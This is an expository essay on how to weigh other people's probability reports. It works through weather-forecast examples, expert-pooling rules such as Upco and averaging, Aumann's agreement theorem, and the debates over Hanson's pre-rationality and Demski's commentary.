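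Elga applies the rule to future selves too. The man who will have forgotten his sushi within a year can stay confident today that he ate it, because his later self would also be confident if he had today's memories. The rule needs a further amendment for cases where you lose track of time. Suppose you are 50% confident that a train will come, and you know that if it does, it will arrive in exactly an hour. You have no watch, so after 55 minutes you will suspect that the hour is over, and your confidence will have dropped to perhaps 40%. That is no reason to lower it now. Under Elga's amended rule, your confidence now should match what it would be after 55 minutes if you also knew that exactly 55 minutes had passed.

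Forecasters rarely tell you what they would think if they had your information. If you can share it with the forecaster and ask again, that is the better option. Otherwise, you have to work out for yourself how much weight to give her report.

### The report as the result of an experiment

Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, offered a general method. He thought of consulting an expert as something like performing an experiment, as Valsecchi explains in *Learning from Experts* (2018). You don't know the result beforehand, and when it arrives you condition on it. To do this you need to know how probable the report was if it is going to rain, and how probable it was if it is going to stay dry. Valsecchi describes a way to estimate the first of these. Imagine that an honest clairvoyant has told you that it will rain, and ask yourself what you would then expect the forecaster to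 say. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem gives

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If you think the forecaster is incompetent, her report is about equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so your own probability barely changes.

To apply this to the 20% and the 90%, suppose it rains on half the days at this time of year, and you and the forecaster both start from that base rate. Your barometer is right on 80% of days, wet or dry. It points to dry weather, so you are 20% confident of rain. Her radar is right on 90% of days, and it points to rain. Suppose too that the two instruments make their errors independently, so if you already knew whether it would rain, the barometer's reading wouldn't help you predict the radar's.

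She announces 90% with probability 0.9 if it is going to rain and 0.1 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Your odds of rain were 1 to 4, so they become 9 to 4, which is a probability of 9/13, or about 69%.

Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, give the general formula for independent evidence of this kind:

new odds = your odds × her odds ÷ odds at the base rate

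You divide by the odds of the base rate because both of you started from it, and it would otherwise count twice. The division makes no difference at a base rate of 50%, where the odds are 1, but it can matter a lot at other base rates. If it rained on only 20% of days, your 20% would reflect no evidence, and the formula would give 90%. If it rained on 90% of days, her 90% would reflect no evidence, and you would stay at 20%.

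### Why not meet in the middle?

A plain average of 20% and 90% is 55%. Another common method, geometric pooling, averages the logarithms of the odds. The odds here are 1/4 and 9, so the pooled odds are the square root of 9/4, or 3 to 2, which is a probability of 60%.

You can't coherently plan, before you hear the forecast, to adopt either average. Given your barometer reading, the probability that she will announce 90% is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, and the probability that she will announce 10% is 74%. Your credences after the two announcements, weighted by these probabilities, must average to your present 20%.

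| Plan | After "90%" | After "10%" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on her report | 69.2% | 2.7% | 20.0% |
| Average the probabilities | 55.0% | 15.0% | 25.4% |
| Average the log odds | 60.0% | 14.3% | 26.2% |
| Adopt her figure | 90.0% | 10.0% | 30.8% |

Adopting her figure fails by the widest margin because she doesn't have your barometer. You expect her report to average 30.8%, so you already know it will tend to be too high.

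A rule with fixed weights can pass this test if it compares her report with the report you expected. In this example, conditioning always moves your credence by 83% of the difference between her figure and 30.8%. According to Genest and Schervish's *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (1985), Bayes' theorem yields a weighted sum of your credence and the experts' figures when you have specified only the average reports you expect and your rule also meets a consistency condition. They also derive a product formula for experts whose opinions are independent given the truth.

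### How much of the evidence you share

Now suppose the forecaster had already seen your barometer when she said 90%. You should then move to 90%, because she has taken your evidence into account. Her other evidence must have favoured rain by 36 to 1 to bring her to 90% despite the barometer.

In an intermediate case, suppose your 20% came from two independent readings, each of which halved the odds of rain, and she had seen only one of them. You should start from her odds of 9 to 1 and halve them for the reading she hadn't seen, which gives 82%. If you had already seen everything she had, you would learn nothing new from her report and should stay at 20%.

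With the same two figures, the right answer can therefore be 20%, 69%, 82% or 90%, depending on what evidence each of you has seen. A fixed weight, such as "count her three times as much as yourself", cannot give all these answers. It might reflect how good her evidence is, but not how much of it you already have. An extreme case is the yes-man in Valsecchi's survey, an adviser who only repeats your own opinion. If you are 80% confident and treat his "80%" as independent evidence, you will raise your confidence to 94% even though he has told you nothing new.

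In *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Morris proved that you should multiply a calibrated expert's probability by your own and then rescale. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (1986) objects that this rule leaves out your beliefs about how the expert's assessment depends on yours. To calibrate the expert properly, people have to assess a complicated likelihood function, which Morris had hoped to spare them.

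Dawid and colleagues show how the weights change when two people's evidence is correlated. In their model, each person has a numerical reading with a normally distributed error, and the combined log odds are a weighted sum of their individual log odds. The table shows the results of their formula for the 20% and the 90%, with a base rate of 50%.

| How well her readings separate wet from dry days | Correlation between your errors | Weight on your log odds | Weight on hers | Where you end up |
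|---|---|---|---|---|
| As well as yours | 0 | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| As well as yours | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 63% |
| Twice as well as yours | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| Twice as well as yours | 0.8 | −1.67 | 1.67 | 99.7% |

In the last row, your doubts about rain make you more confident of it than she is. This is reasonable when both readings share most of their error, because comparing them cancels much of it. In this model, her reading tends to be higher than yours on wet days and lower on dry days, so if hers is much higher, that is strong evidence of rain.

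The table also shows when it would be right to average the two log odds equally. If the two readings are equally good, each weight approaches one half as the correlation between them approaches 1. At a correlation of exactly 1, you would both have the same reading, so you could not have disagreed.

### The same evidence, judged differently

These calculations assume that you and the forecaster interpret evidence in the same way and disagree only because you have seen different things. But people also disagree about evidence they share. In an example of Elga's, you and a friend watch a horse race, and you think she is as good a judge of races as you are. You are confident that Horse A won, and she is just as confident that Horse B did. Elga argues that you should be only 50% confident that you are right. If it were reasonable to be 70% confident instead, then after many such disagreements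 you could conclude that you were the better judge just because she kept disagreeing with you, without ever being told who won.

On what Elga calls the equal weight view, your confidence that you are right should equal the confidence you would have had before thinking the question through, given the circumstances in which you came to disagree. This is not a rule for averaging probabilities. In Christensen's example, you and a friend work out your shares of the bill for a modest dinner, and you get $28 while she gets $280. Before doing the sum, you might well have thought that if her answer struck you as absurd, she was probably wrong. You can then favour your own answer. But if she finds your answer equally absurd, and you have each been right in about half of your past disputes of this kind, your confidence should go back to 50%.

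It can be hard to tell whether two people have the same evidence. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) describes two people who can tell male chicks from female ones by sight but can't explain how. Looking at the same chick, one is 70% confident that it is male and the other is 90% confident, but they may be responding to different cues. If the cues are the same, the right probability is probably between 70% and 90%, but if they are independent and half of all chicks are male, it is about 95%.

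### Shortcuts and their limits

Conditioning on reports is a great deal of work. As Roussos points out, you would need credences about every figure that any expert might announce on any subject, including subjects you have never heard of. The result also depends on your own prior, and he doubts that an ignorant opinion about hurricanes should affect your response to a reliable forecast of one. Easwaran and colleagues agree that conditioning is the correct standard for anyone who has the necessary credences, but they offer a heuristic for everyone else. They call it Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". If you have credence p and someone else has q, you both move to

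pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Upco combines probabilities of 20% and 90% into 69%. It gives the same result as conditioning whenever a report of q has a likelihood ratio of q to 1 − q, as the radar report did.

They prefer Upco to plain averaging partly because the result of averaging depends on the order in which you meet people. If you are at 20% and average with someone at 90% and then with someone at 50%, you end at 52.5%, but in the opposite order you end at 62.5%. Averaging also gives different results depending on whether you do it before or after learning something else. Suppose you are at 20%, the forecaster is at 90%, and only you learn something that quadruples the odds of rain. You end at 83% if you average before learning it and at 70% if you average afterward. Upco gives 90% either way.

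The most important difference between averaging and Upco appears when you and a colleague agree. If you are each 80% confident, averaging leaves you both at 80%, while Upco raises you both to 94%. No average can produce this effect, which Easwaran and colleagues call synergy. It is reasonable if you each have separate evidence for the same conclusion.

But Upco gives the wrong answer when people agree because of something they both knew at the start. Suppose two people each think that a fair die has a 1/6 probability of landing on six. Upco combines their probabilities into 1/26, as if each had found separate evidence against a six. Dividing the combined odds by the base-rate odds brings the probability back to 1/6.

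Averaging log odds gives a group the same result whether its members pool their probabilities before or after updating on a new fact they all learn. If two members start at 20% and 90%, and the fact quadruples each member's odds, the pooled odds are 6 to 1 in either order. The method therefore works well for keeping a group's opinion up to date, but not for learning from what the other members know.

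Philosophers have also asked whether plain averaging can ever agree with conditioning. In 2012 Katie Steele defended averaging against Richard Bradley's argument that the two conflict, but she found more extensive problems with averaging. In 2018 Bradley looked at cases where conditioning calls for full or partial deference to other people, and concluded that averaging is compatible with conditioning only in trivial circumstances.

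The right formula can even depend on which question you ask about the same evidence. In *Updating on the evidence of others*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) discuss two friends who want to know how a coin is biased. Both start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and then each privately tosses the coin 20 times. One gets 5 heads and the other gets 15. Averaging their opinions produces a curve with two humps, as if the coin probably favoured one side. Yet the 40 tosses include 20 heads, which suggests a nearly fair coin. If the friends instead multiply their probabilities for each possible bias and rescale the results so they total 1, they get exactly the opinion that all 40 tosses support.

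This works because the two sets of tosses are independent once you know the bias, though not if you know only the result of the next toss. Suppose two people have each seen 7 heads in 8 tosses, so that each is 80% confident that the next toss will land heads. All 16 tosses together support 83% confidence, but Upco gives 94%.

Pettigrew and Weisberg also explain what to do if the other person didn't start with a uniform prior. If you know her prior, you can divide it out of her reported probability. If you don't, you can still use Upco, which gives the result of applying all the evidence to a combination of her prior and yours. That may be acceptable if you respect her judgement as well as her information.

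### Two trusted experts who may disagree

Suppose you would adopt either of two forecasters' figures if you heard only that one. Gallow proved in 2018 that you can't also coherently plan to use a weighted average with fixed positive weights when you hear both, unless you are certain that the forecasters will agree.

To see why, let p and q be their figures, and suppose you plan to adopt λp + (1 − λ)q. If you hear only p, your credence is p. It must also equal the average of the credences you might have after hearing q as well, so

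p = λp + (1 − λ) E(q | p)

This is true only if E(q | p) = p, which means that once you hear the first figure, you expect the second to equal it on average. By the same reasoning, E(p | q) = q. It follows that E(pq) equals both E(p²) and E(q²), so E[(p − q)²] = 0 and you must be certain that the two figures are equal. Dawid and colleagues had already reached this conclusion in 1995, and pointed out that much of the literature on averaging experts assumed weights of this kind.

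They also show that a weighted sum can be coherent if it includes the prior that everyone started with, but the three weights can't all be positive. In the example with 7 heads in 8 tosses, each person's 80% has a weight of 5/9 and the original 50% has a weight of −1/9, which gives 83%. The negative weight corrects for counting the prior twice, since both people's figures already include it.

Weatherson discusses a more general result from Snow Zhang, which allows the compromise to vary from case to case. If each expert can announce only finitely many figures, you can't always plan to land strictly between them when they disagree. Suppose you adopt their common figure when they agree, and the highest figure either might announce is 95%. When one expert announces 95%, your credence must become 95%. But if the other might announce something lower, you would sometimes drop below 95% and never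 rise above it, so your later credences would average less than 95%. The other must therefore announce 95% too. The same argument applies to the next highest figure, and so on.

In the barometer and radar example, 20% and 90% combine to a figure between them. But 60% and 90% would combine to 93%, higher than either, because both are above the base rate and so each is evidence for rain.

The argument fails if there is no highest figure, and Weatherson constructs a case where you can always compromise. Three independent quantities each follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the claim is that their sum is positive. One expert knows the first quantity, and the other knows the sum of the first two. A fair coin toss that you don't see determines which expert is which. You would defer to the better-informed one if you knew who it was, and their figures help you tell, because more information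 tends to produce more extreme opinions. If they announce 75% and 95%, you should be about 97% sure that the second is better informed, and your own probability for the claim should be about 94%. The weights you give the experts depend on the figures they announce, so this doesn't contradict Gallow's theorem.

### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

Philosophers have a similar but less mathematical debate about epistemic authorities, people whose beliefs are better founded than yours. Linda Zagzebski defends preemptionism, the view that an authority's belief replaces your own reasons for and against a claim. Jennifer Lackey and others defend the total evidence view, on which the authority's belief is one more reason to weigh with those you have. In the weather example, replacing your reasons gives a probability of 90%, and weighing them together with the authority's belief gives 69%.

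The main argument for replacement is that if an authority has a better track record than you, mixing your own reasons with hers can only make you less accurate than she is. The two instruments can be used to test this argument.

| Barometer and radar | Share of days | How often the radar is right |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 74% | 97% |
| Disagree | 26% | 69% |

The track-record argument is correct if you want only a verdict of rain or no rain. Following the radar on every day in the table will make you right 90% of the time, and siding with the barometer against it on any day lowers your expected success.

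Even if you trust the radar more than yourself, it doesn't follow that you should adopt its probability. Someone who ignores the barometer is 90% confident in the radar's verdict every day, which is too high when the instruments disagree and too low when they agree. Their expected Brier score is 0.090, worse than the 0.075 expected for someone who uses both instruments. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 80 cents, and the radar points to rain but the barometer doesn't. Someone who ignores the barometer will buy the ticket and lose 11 cents on average.

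The calculation gives a different result if the forecaster has already seen the barometer, and a defender of replacement can say that authorities have usually considered a layperson's reasons. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a version of replacement in which learning what an authority believes defeats your own reasons, so you may no longer rely on them. This is plausible when a patient's reasons come from a popular article whose contents the doctor already knows, but much less plausible when the patient has a symptom the doctor hasn't heard about.

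Critics also object that replacement means trusting an authority blindly. If the authority announces something monstrous or absurd, you have no reasons left to reject it, because you have set your own aside. Preemptionists can reply that you should replace your reasons only if the speaker really is an authority, and an absurd announcement is evidence that she isn't. But you need the reasons you set aside to recognise that the announcement is absurd.

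On the total evidence view, the same reasons bear on both the claim and its source. Suppose you are 99% sure that a forecasting service is working. A working service might predict a rain of eggplants one time in a billion, and a broken one might do so one time in a thousand. If you see that prediction, the odds that the service is broken become about 10,000 to 1.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the debate to AI systems that are more reliable than human experts in some field. He argues that the objections to replacement are stronger for these systems, though he thinks the track-record argument is also especially tempting because their records can be so good. A user who knows that a system performs well may assume that it has already taken the user's own reasons into account. A doctor who defers to a diagnostic system may not know which features of the case affected the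 diagnosis, and so gives up their own reasons without learning the system's. Lange adds that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can warn people about a human expert's mistakes, though a reported probability of 60% does convey some doubt that a bare verdict would not.

Lange proposes that users should defer by default but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations: the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The person with the barometer is in the fourth situation. Under Lange's rule, that person should not defer automatically, but the rule doesn't specify what credence to adopt. The person can use the likelihood ratio to work that out. When none of the four situations applies,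 Lange's version of the total evidence view leads to much the same advice as replacement.

### Exchanging probabilities until you agree

The forecaster could also learn from your probability. In the weather example, one exchange is enough for the two of you to agree. If she knows about your barometer, hearing your 20% would move her from 90% to 69%, the same probability you reached after hearing hers.

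Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. Suppose you and a friend share a prior, and it is common knowledge that your credence is 20%. Consider the set of worlds that are possible given everything that is common knowledge between you. This set divides into parts, one for each body of evidence you might have. The shared prior conditioned on each part gives 20%, so conditioned on the whole set it also gives 20%. If it were also common knowledge that your friend's credence is 90%, the same prior conditioned on the same set would have to give 90%, which is impossible.

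The theorem leaves open how people come to have common knowledge of their credences. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that, if there are finitely many possibilities, people can reach common knowledge by announcing their credences in turn. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 9, and the claim is that it is 3 or 4. You will learn which of the ranges 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the number. Your friend will learn whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or equal to 9. You both know this arrangement. The number drawn is 1.

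You announce 1/3, and your friend announces 1/2. You now know that the number is in 1–4, but you already knew that it was in 1–3, so you announce 1/3 again. Your friend learns something new from this, because if you had been told "4–6", you would have been certain by now that the number was 4 and announced 100%. Your friend therefore rules out 4 and moves to 1/3.

People can agree on a probability without having pooled what they know, because a probability can leave out evidence that the other person needs. Suppose you and a friend each see one of two fair coins after they are tossed, and the claim is that the coins match. You both announce 50%, and you can repeat this forever without learning anything. If you told each other what you had seen, you would both be certain whether the coins match.

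Aumann's theorem also requires a common prior and perfect conditioning, which is more than one can expect of a human and an AI model. Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth replaced these assumptions with a form of calibration in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024). In their basic protocol, a model and a person predict the outcomes of a long series of cases. In each case they take turns announcing their current estimates until the estimates are close. Roughly, each party must be calibrated given what the other has just said. For instance, the event should happen in about 70% of the cases where the person said 20% and the model then said 70%. You can check this against outcomes without knowing either party's prior.

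Such parties come to agree because every substantial disagreement leads to an improvement in accuracy, and the amount of error they can remove is limited. If the person reports p and the model, given p, outputs a calibrated q, the model's expected squared error, or Brier score, is lower than the person's by (p − q)². If the parties still differ by more than 10 percentage points on at least a tenth of cases, each further round reduces the average squared error by at least 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001. The error can't start above 1, so this can't go on for more than 1,000 rounds. This calculation ignores errors in calibration, but it has the same form as a limit that Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 for people with a common prior.

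Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to convert an existing prediction algorithm into one that meets the calibration condition. Whether a particular person meets it depends on that person's record. Calibrated parties can agree and still leave information unused, as in the example of the two coins. In a 2025 paper with further co-authors, Collina and colleagues gave guarantees that the final predictions are nearly as accurate as those of the best predictor in a chosen class that can use both parties' information, even though the parties share only their predictions.

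## Preferring another prior to your own

When two people disagree only because they started from different priors, one of them might suspect that the other's prior is better. People seem to doubt their own priors in this way, for instance when they decide they were born too gloomy and try to correct for it. Yet a short argument appears to show that no coherent reasoner can prefer another prior to their own.

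### The argument that nobody can

The argument has three premises. First, you have to use your own credences to judge how accurate a prior is likely to be, because you have no others. Second, if your credences are coherent, you expect them to be more accurate than any other particular probability function, on any strictly proper score. Third, another person's prior is a particular probability function. It follows that you can't expect her prior to be more accurate than yours.

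In the earlier example of the coin that might be weighted, suppose you start with a 1% credence that the coin is weighted and a friend starts with 50%. You expect a Brier loss of about 0.01 from your own credence and 0.25 from hers. She expects 0.25 from her own credence and 0.49 from yours.

Seeing how the coin lands doesn't help. After three heads in a row, you are 6% confident that the coin is weighted and she is 85% confident. Her prior gave three heads a probability of 43% and yours gave it only 13%, but this is no further reason to favour her prior, because you have already taken the three heads into account by conditioning on them. You think the coin is probably fair and she was lucky. You now expect a loss of 0.05 from your credence and 0.69 from hers.

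The argument can fail in three ways. You may not know the other prior's values, you may know how to calculate them but not have done so, or you may have learned something about where the two priors came from.

You can prefer another prior to your own without knowing what probabilities it assigns, for the same reason that you can trust a forecaster who has yet to speak. A coin dealer's prior that a coin is weighted is probably high in towns where weighted coins are common and low where they are rare, so you can expect it to be more accurate than your 1%. But you prefer the dealer's prior only because, according to your own, dealers are likely to be well informed.

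Suppose the other prior is a published computer program that takes a week to produce an answer. Its output is a mathematical fact, and the usual rules require a probability of 1 for every mathematical truth. A perfectly coherent reasoner would therefore already know the output, so this exception applies only to reasoners with limited time to think.

In the remaining exception, a person doubts their own prior because of how they came to have it. They may think, for example, that they were born too gloomy. They already know both priors and have no calculation left to finish.

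### Hanson's argument about origins

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson argues that beliefs about where priors come from limit which priors it is rational to have. In standard Bayesian models, everyone knows everyone's prior in every possible state of the world, so nobody can wonder which prior they might have had instead, or what caused them to have the one they do.

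Hanson therefore uses a larger model, in which each possibility specifies both a state of the world and who has which prior. A pre-prior, q, is a probability function over these larger possibilities. It represents what you would think reasonable to believe about the world and the causes of people's priors if you didn't yet know which prior you would get. Different people may have different pre-priors. His pre-rationality condition, for two people, is

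q(A | you get ρ and she gets σ) = ρ(A)

Your pre-prior, conditioned on who gets which prior, must match the prior you got. This is Reflection with your pre-prior as the principal and your prior as the expert. Modesty is not a problem here, because in Hanson's model everyone is certain what the priors are.

Her prior, σ, does not appear on the right-hand side, so once you take your own prior into account, learning hers must give you no further information about A. But your own prior must be informative about A. If ρ gives A a higher probability than another prior you might have had, then A must be more likely when you get ρ than when you get the other prior.

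To see how demanding this is, suppose a gene makes people optimists or pessimists, and you and your sister each had an even chance of inheriting either version, independently of each other. An optimist's prior gives a new medical treatment a 60% probability of working, and a pessimist's gives it 40%. You are an optimist and your sister is a pessimist. The table shows the probability that the treatment works, given each combination of versions you and she might have inherited.

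| Who inherits what | Your pre-prior must give | Your sister's pre-prior must give | If the gene has nothing to do with the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both optimists | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| You an optimist, she a pessimist | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| You a pessimist, she an optimist | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both pessimists | 40% | 40% | 50% |

You can meet the condition only if you believe that the treatment is more likely to work when you inherit optimism. You then believe that if it works, you had a 60% chance of inheriting the optimistic version. Your sister has to believe the same about herself. So the two of you disagree about the treatment and also about how your genes are related to it, which is the "origin dispute" of Hanson's title.

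If you accept ordinary genetics, you think the treatment would be just as likely to work if you and your sister had swapped genes. Your pre-prior then gives the same figure in the two middle rows, so it can't match your prior in both if your prior is 60% in one and 40% in the other. To be pre-rational, you would have to give the treatment the same probability whichever gene you had inherited. The condition doesn't determine that probability, and the 50% in the last column is only an example.

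In Hanson's example, two astronomers know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that their own prior tends to favour a smaller universe only when the universe is more likely to be small, and that the other's prior is connected to the universe's size only through their own. This is hard to believe if the priors differ because of genes, since there is little reason to think that genes are correlated with the size of the universe.

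Hanson argues that he can use genetics here, even though people learn about it long after they acquire their priors, because the same conclusions follow when both sides of the equation are conditioned on any background information. He also considers priors that children copy from the adults around them. Standard theories of culture give little reason to think that some children are better at picking out the attitudes that track the truth. If some children extract more information from what they see, that is a difference in evidence, not in priors. He allows that a prior might depend on the average genetic attitude of the species, but this would not justify differences between its members.

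In *Rationality Requires Common Priors* (2018), Hanson imagines you learning that someone put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior. You would probably want to reverse the change. If you keep a prior that differs from other people's, you have to believe that yours had special origins. He thinks the easy way to avoid this belief is to have the same prior as everyone else. Having a common prior also affects whether people can rationally disagree. Suppose you tell a friend that you expect her future estimate of some quantity to be higher than your present one. If the two of you have the same prior and condition perfectly, she will take your warning into account, so you can't still expect her estimate to be too high. Experiments show that people often do expect such disagreements to persist.

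### Can a reasoner become pre-rational?

Abram Demski (2018), in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, finds Hanson's conclusion attractive but isn't sure the argument works. He discusses an example from Wei Dai in which a programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The robot ends up believing two-thirds, and it knows how the programmer chose.

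To be pre-rational, the robot would have to believe that its programmer's flip was correlated with how other coins land. It knows this is false, so it isn't pre-rational, although it violates no law of probability. Wei Dai concluded that pre-rationality amounts to believing that a rational process created you. Hanson replied that he saw little connection, because the point is to consider the information in the way you were created. Demski understands Hanson to mean that once you learn that part of your prior came from a random process, you should remove the influence of that process, and that you could then regard the rest as well founded.

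Hanson suggested doing this by adopting whatever probability the pre-prior gives and treating the prior one happens to have as a mere label. Wei Dai answered that this would leave the robot with the prior it started with. The robot has to form its pre-prior from its own opinions, and it believes that coins land heads two-thirds of the time, regardless of which prior the programmer gave it. If it conditions on having received the two-thirds prior, it gets two-thirds again. Pre-rationality fails only for the other prior it might have received.

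In the comments on Demski's post, Hanson says he isn't much moved by the demand for a method that makes anyone fully rational from any starting point. He thinks that problem is too hard to solve all at once, so he prefers to collect constraints on rationality one at a time. Demski replies that Wei Dai asked only about a robot that already meets the usual standards. He compares Hanson's paper to the one in which John Nash first proposed an equilibrium for games, without explaining how players would reach it. Demski grants that it would have been unfair to ask Nash for a complete theory. But game theorists have since found that such equilibria are often hard to reach, and Demski thinks that if nobody can explain how to become pre-rational, this would eventually count against the condition.

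Another example suggests that the condition is sometimes too strong. Riana wins in a lottery a kit for building an AI, and her AI gives each ticket in the next lottery a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning. If Sally, who is superstitious, had won the kit instead, her AI would have given her next ticket a 1-in-10 chance. Riana's AI can be pre-rational only if it believes that Sally's ticket would then really have had a 1-in-10 chance. It seems more sensible for the AI to think that Sally would have built a worse AI. Hanson accepts that someone who believes "a crazy programmer would have given me crazy beliefs" is not pre-rational as he defined it. He says he mainly wanted to show that sane people who all believe each other to be sane cannot agree to disagree.

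This reply makes the argument less general. If the condition covers every prior you might have had, Riana's AI fails it, but if it covers only the prior you actually have, the two-thirds robot passes. To get the intended result in both cases, you have to decide which other possible priors are sane, and the argument includes no method for doing that. The argument is most convincing for siblings and other pairs where neither person can point to anything that makes their own prior the sane one.

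Demski's more basic doubt is that no actual reasoner has a pre-prior, so it isn't clear why a rule about pre-priors should persuade anyone. He would rather find conditions on ordinary priors that have the same effect. For example, suppose cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's memory and change its probabilities. Its designers could give it a prior that leads it to repair itself when it finds evidence of such a change, provided the damage is not too great. The robot would then correct for a random influence without a pre-prior, but only because its designers had foreseen the problem.

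### Would an average be better?

A LessWrong page, *Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, describes an AI whose drunk programmer set its optimism by mashing the number pad. The AI learns to predict the world accurately, but its optimism or pessimism still skews its views about anything it hasn't learned. A natural remedy is to average over the priors it might have had. Demski also thinks it seems reasonable to average your beliefs with another person's if you find that the two of you differ only because of genetic chance. He doesn't think averaging your values is equally reasonable, although he admits the line between beliefs and values is blurry.

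zulupineapple, a commenter on Demski's post, objected that averaging worthless opinions is pointless. Suppose everyone rolls a die at birth for each of many claims and uses a tenth of the result as their prior for that claim. Someone who rolls a 6 starts with 60%, while the population's average is 35%. The commenter saw no reason to prefer 35%. Demski answered that averaging reduces expected squared error because it removes random variation and leaves any bias unchanged. The table shows expected Brier losses before anyone rolls.

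| Credence | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of your own roll | 0.452 | 0.152 |
| The population's average, 35% | 0.423 | 0.123 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

So averaging can help even if nothing made people's priors track the truth. The rolls had nothing to do with the claims, yet moving to the average reduces the expected loss by 0.029 whether the claim is true or false. But that doesn't make 35% a good credence. If half of the claims are true, the average has an expected loss of 0.273, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every claim 50%.

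An average of people's priors can carry information about particular claims only if the individual priors do. Suppose evolution or experience had raised people's average prior to 45% for true claims and lowered it to 25% for false ones. Each person's prior would still be noisy, but someone who knew these two figures could tell from the average which claims were true.

Squared error may also be the wrong measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this undermines the case for averaging, and gave a measure for which the case fails. Demski notes that this measure isn't convex, so an average of two credences can have a higher loss than the average of their losses. He expects most measures that matter in practice to be convex. He adds that averaging is better than doing nothing but worse than a proper Bayesian update.

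Even on squared error, the case for averaging may not persuade anyone who has already rolled. A person who rolled a 6 is 60% confident of the claim, so they expect a loss of 0.24 if they stay at 60% and 0.30 if they move to 35%. A person would expect the saving of 0.029 before knowing their roll, so the argument, like Hanson's, will persuade only someone who is already willing to judge their prior from that earlier point of view.

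Another commenter, Dacyn, argued for that view. If you trust your own beliefs because evolution shaped human minds to be roughly accurate, you have the same reason to trust the average of everyone's beliefs, which is less noisy. Zulupineapple replied that evolution probably put little pressure on beliefs that people couldn't easily test, and that an average over sane, educated adults should do better than one that includes toddlers.

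*Ingroup Deference*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that a market price combines traders' information with an average of their priors, weighted by wealth. Everyone has reason to want the information, but it isn't clear why anyone should want that average of priors.

The post shows how to learn from people's evidence without deciding whose prior is best. In its example, half of a population are sceptics, who start with a credence of 1/3 in some claim, and half are enthusiasts, who start with 1/2. A researcher then studies the claim. Everyone agrees that her research has a 10% chance of justifying an increase of 1/6 in anyone's credence, a 10% chance of justifying a decrease of 1/6, and an 80% chance of being uninformative. She ends up at 1/2. She might be a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing, and the second explanation is eight times as likely. Most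 people therefore increase their credence by only 1/54, to about 35% if they are sceptics and 52% if they are enthusiasts. But someone who knows that she began as a sceptic can infer that her research supported the claim, and should move to at least 1/2 even if they are a sceptic too, while sceptics who don't know this stay near 35%.

### Planning to agree and actually agreeing

Suppose your credence in the treatment, conditional on your sister giving it 40%, is 40%. That is your conditional credence now, and you might still not move to 40% when she tells you her figure. In Demski's terminology, you *endorse* another function's probability for a claim if your own probability for the claim, conditional on the other function giving it p, is p. He uses *deference* for actually moving to p when you learn the other function's probability. Reflection and Total Trust are both kinds of endorsement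 in this sense, since they concern conditional probabilities.

The distinction came out of an exchange with a commenter who took Demski's definition to describe someone updating after hearing another's belief. The commenter pointed out that Bayes' theorem relates the probabilities you have at one time, while Bayesian inference is a policy for changing them. Demski preferred to keep the definition in terms of conditional probabilities. He compared a conditional probability to a plan for updating, which you might not follow exactly when the time comes. You can find out what you endorse by examining your present credences, but it is harder to know what you would defer to. If your updates will differ from your conditional probabilities, he thinks you don't know in advance where they will take you. You may also never hear the other person's opinion, and then there is no update to examine.

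A patient might endorse her doctor's estimate of an operation's risk before hearing it, then be too frightened to believe the figure of 5%. Conversely, you might not endorse what a persuasive speaker will say, because you know he is unreliable, but end up believing it anyway. A coherent reasoner who always updates by conditioning would do neither.

The commenter had also considered a simpler relation, in which one function endorses another if both give the claim the same probability. Demski replied that if we could endorse only functions that share our opinions, we could never improve. His definition avoids this because it treats the other function's probability as unknown.

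Endorsing one source over another doesn't produce a ranking from best to worst. Demski had expected that if you would follow Zoe when she disagrees with Yusuf, and Yusuf when he disagrees with Xavier, you would follow Zoe over Xavier, but a commenter found a counterexample. Zoe and Yusuf each peek at a coin, and Zoe reports it correctly 99% of the time and Yusuf 75%. Xavier says "1" if Zoe got it wrong and "0" if she got it right. You would follow Zoe over Yusuf because she is more reliable, and Yusuf over Xavier because Xavier's report adds no information about the coin to Yusuf's. But if you hear from Zoe and Xavier, and Xavier says "1", you should believe the opposite of what Zoe said.

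Updates can also differ from conditional probabilities because people keep thinking. Anyone who hasn't worked out everything that follows from their beliefs can change their mind without learning anything new about the world.

### A market in mathematical claims

Such a reasoner needs a theory that doesn't require certainty about every mathematical truth. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every claim in a formal language, including claims about its own probabilities, and improves them over time. Demski considers this a somewhat helpful account of what a reasoner should do when it discovers a Dutch book against its own beliefs.

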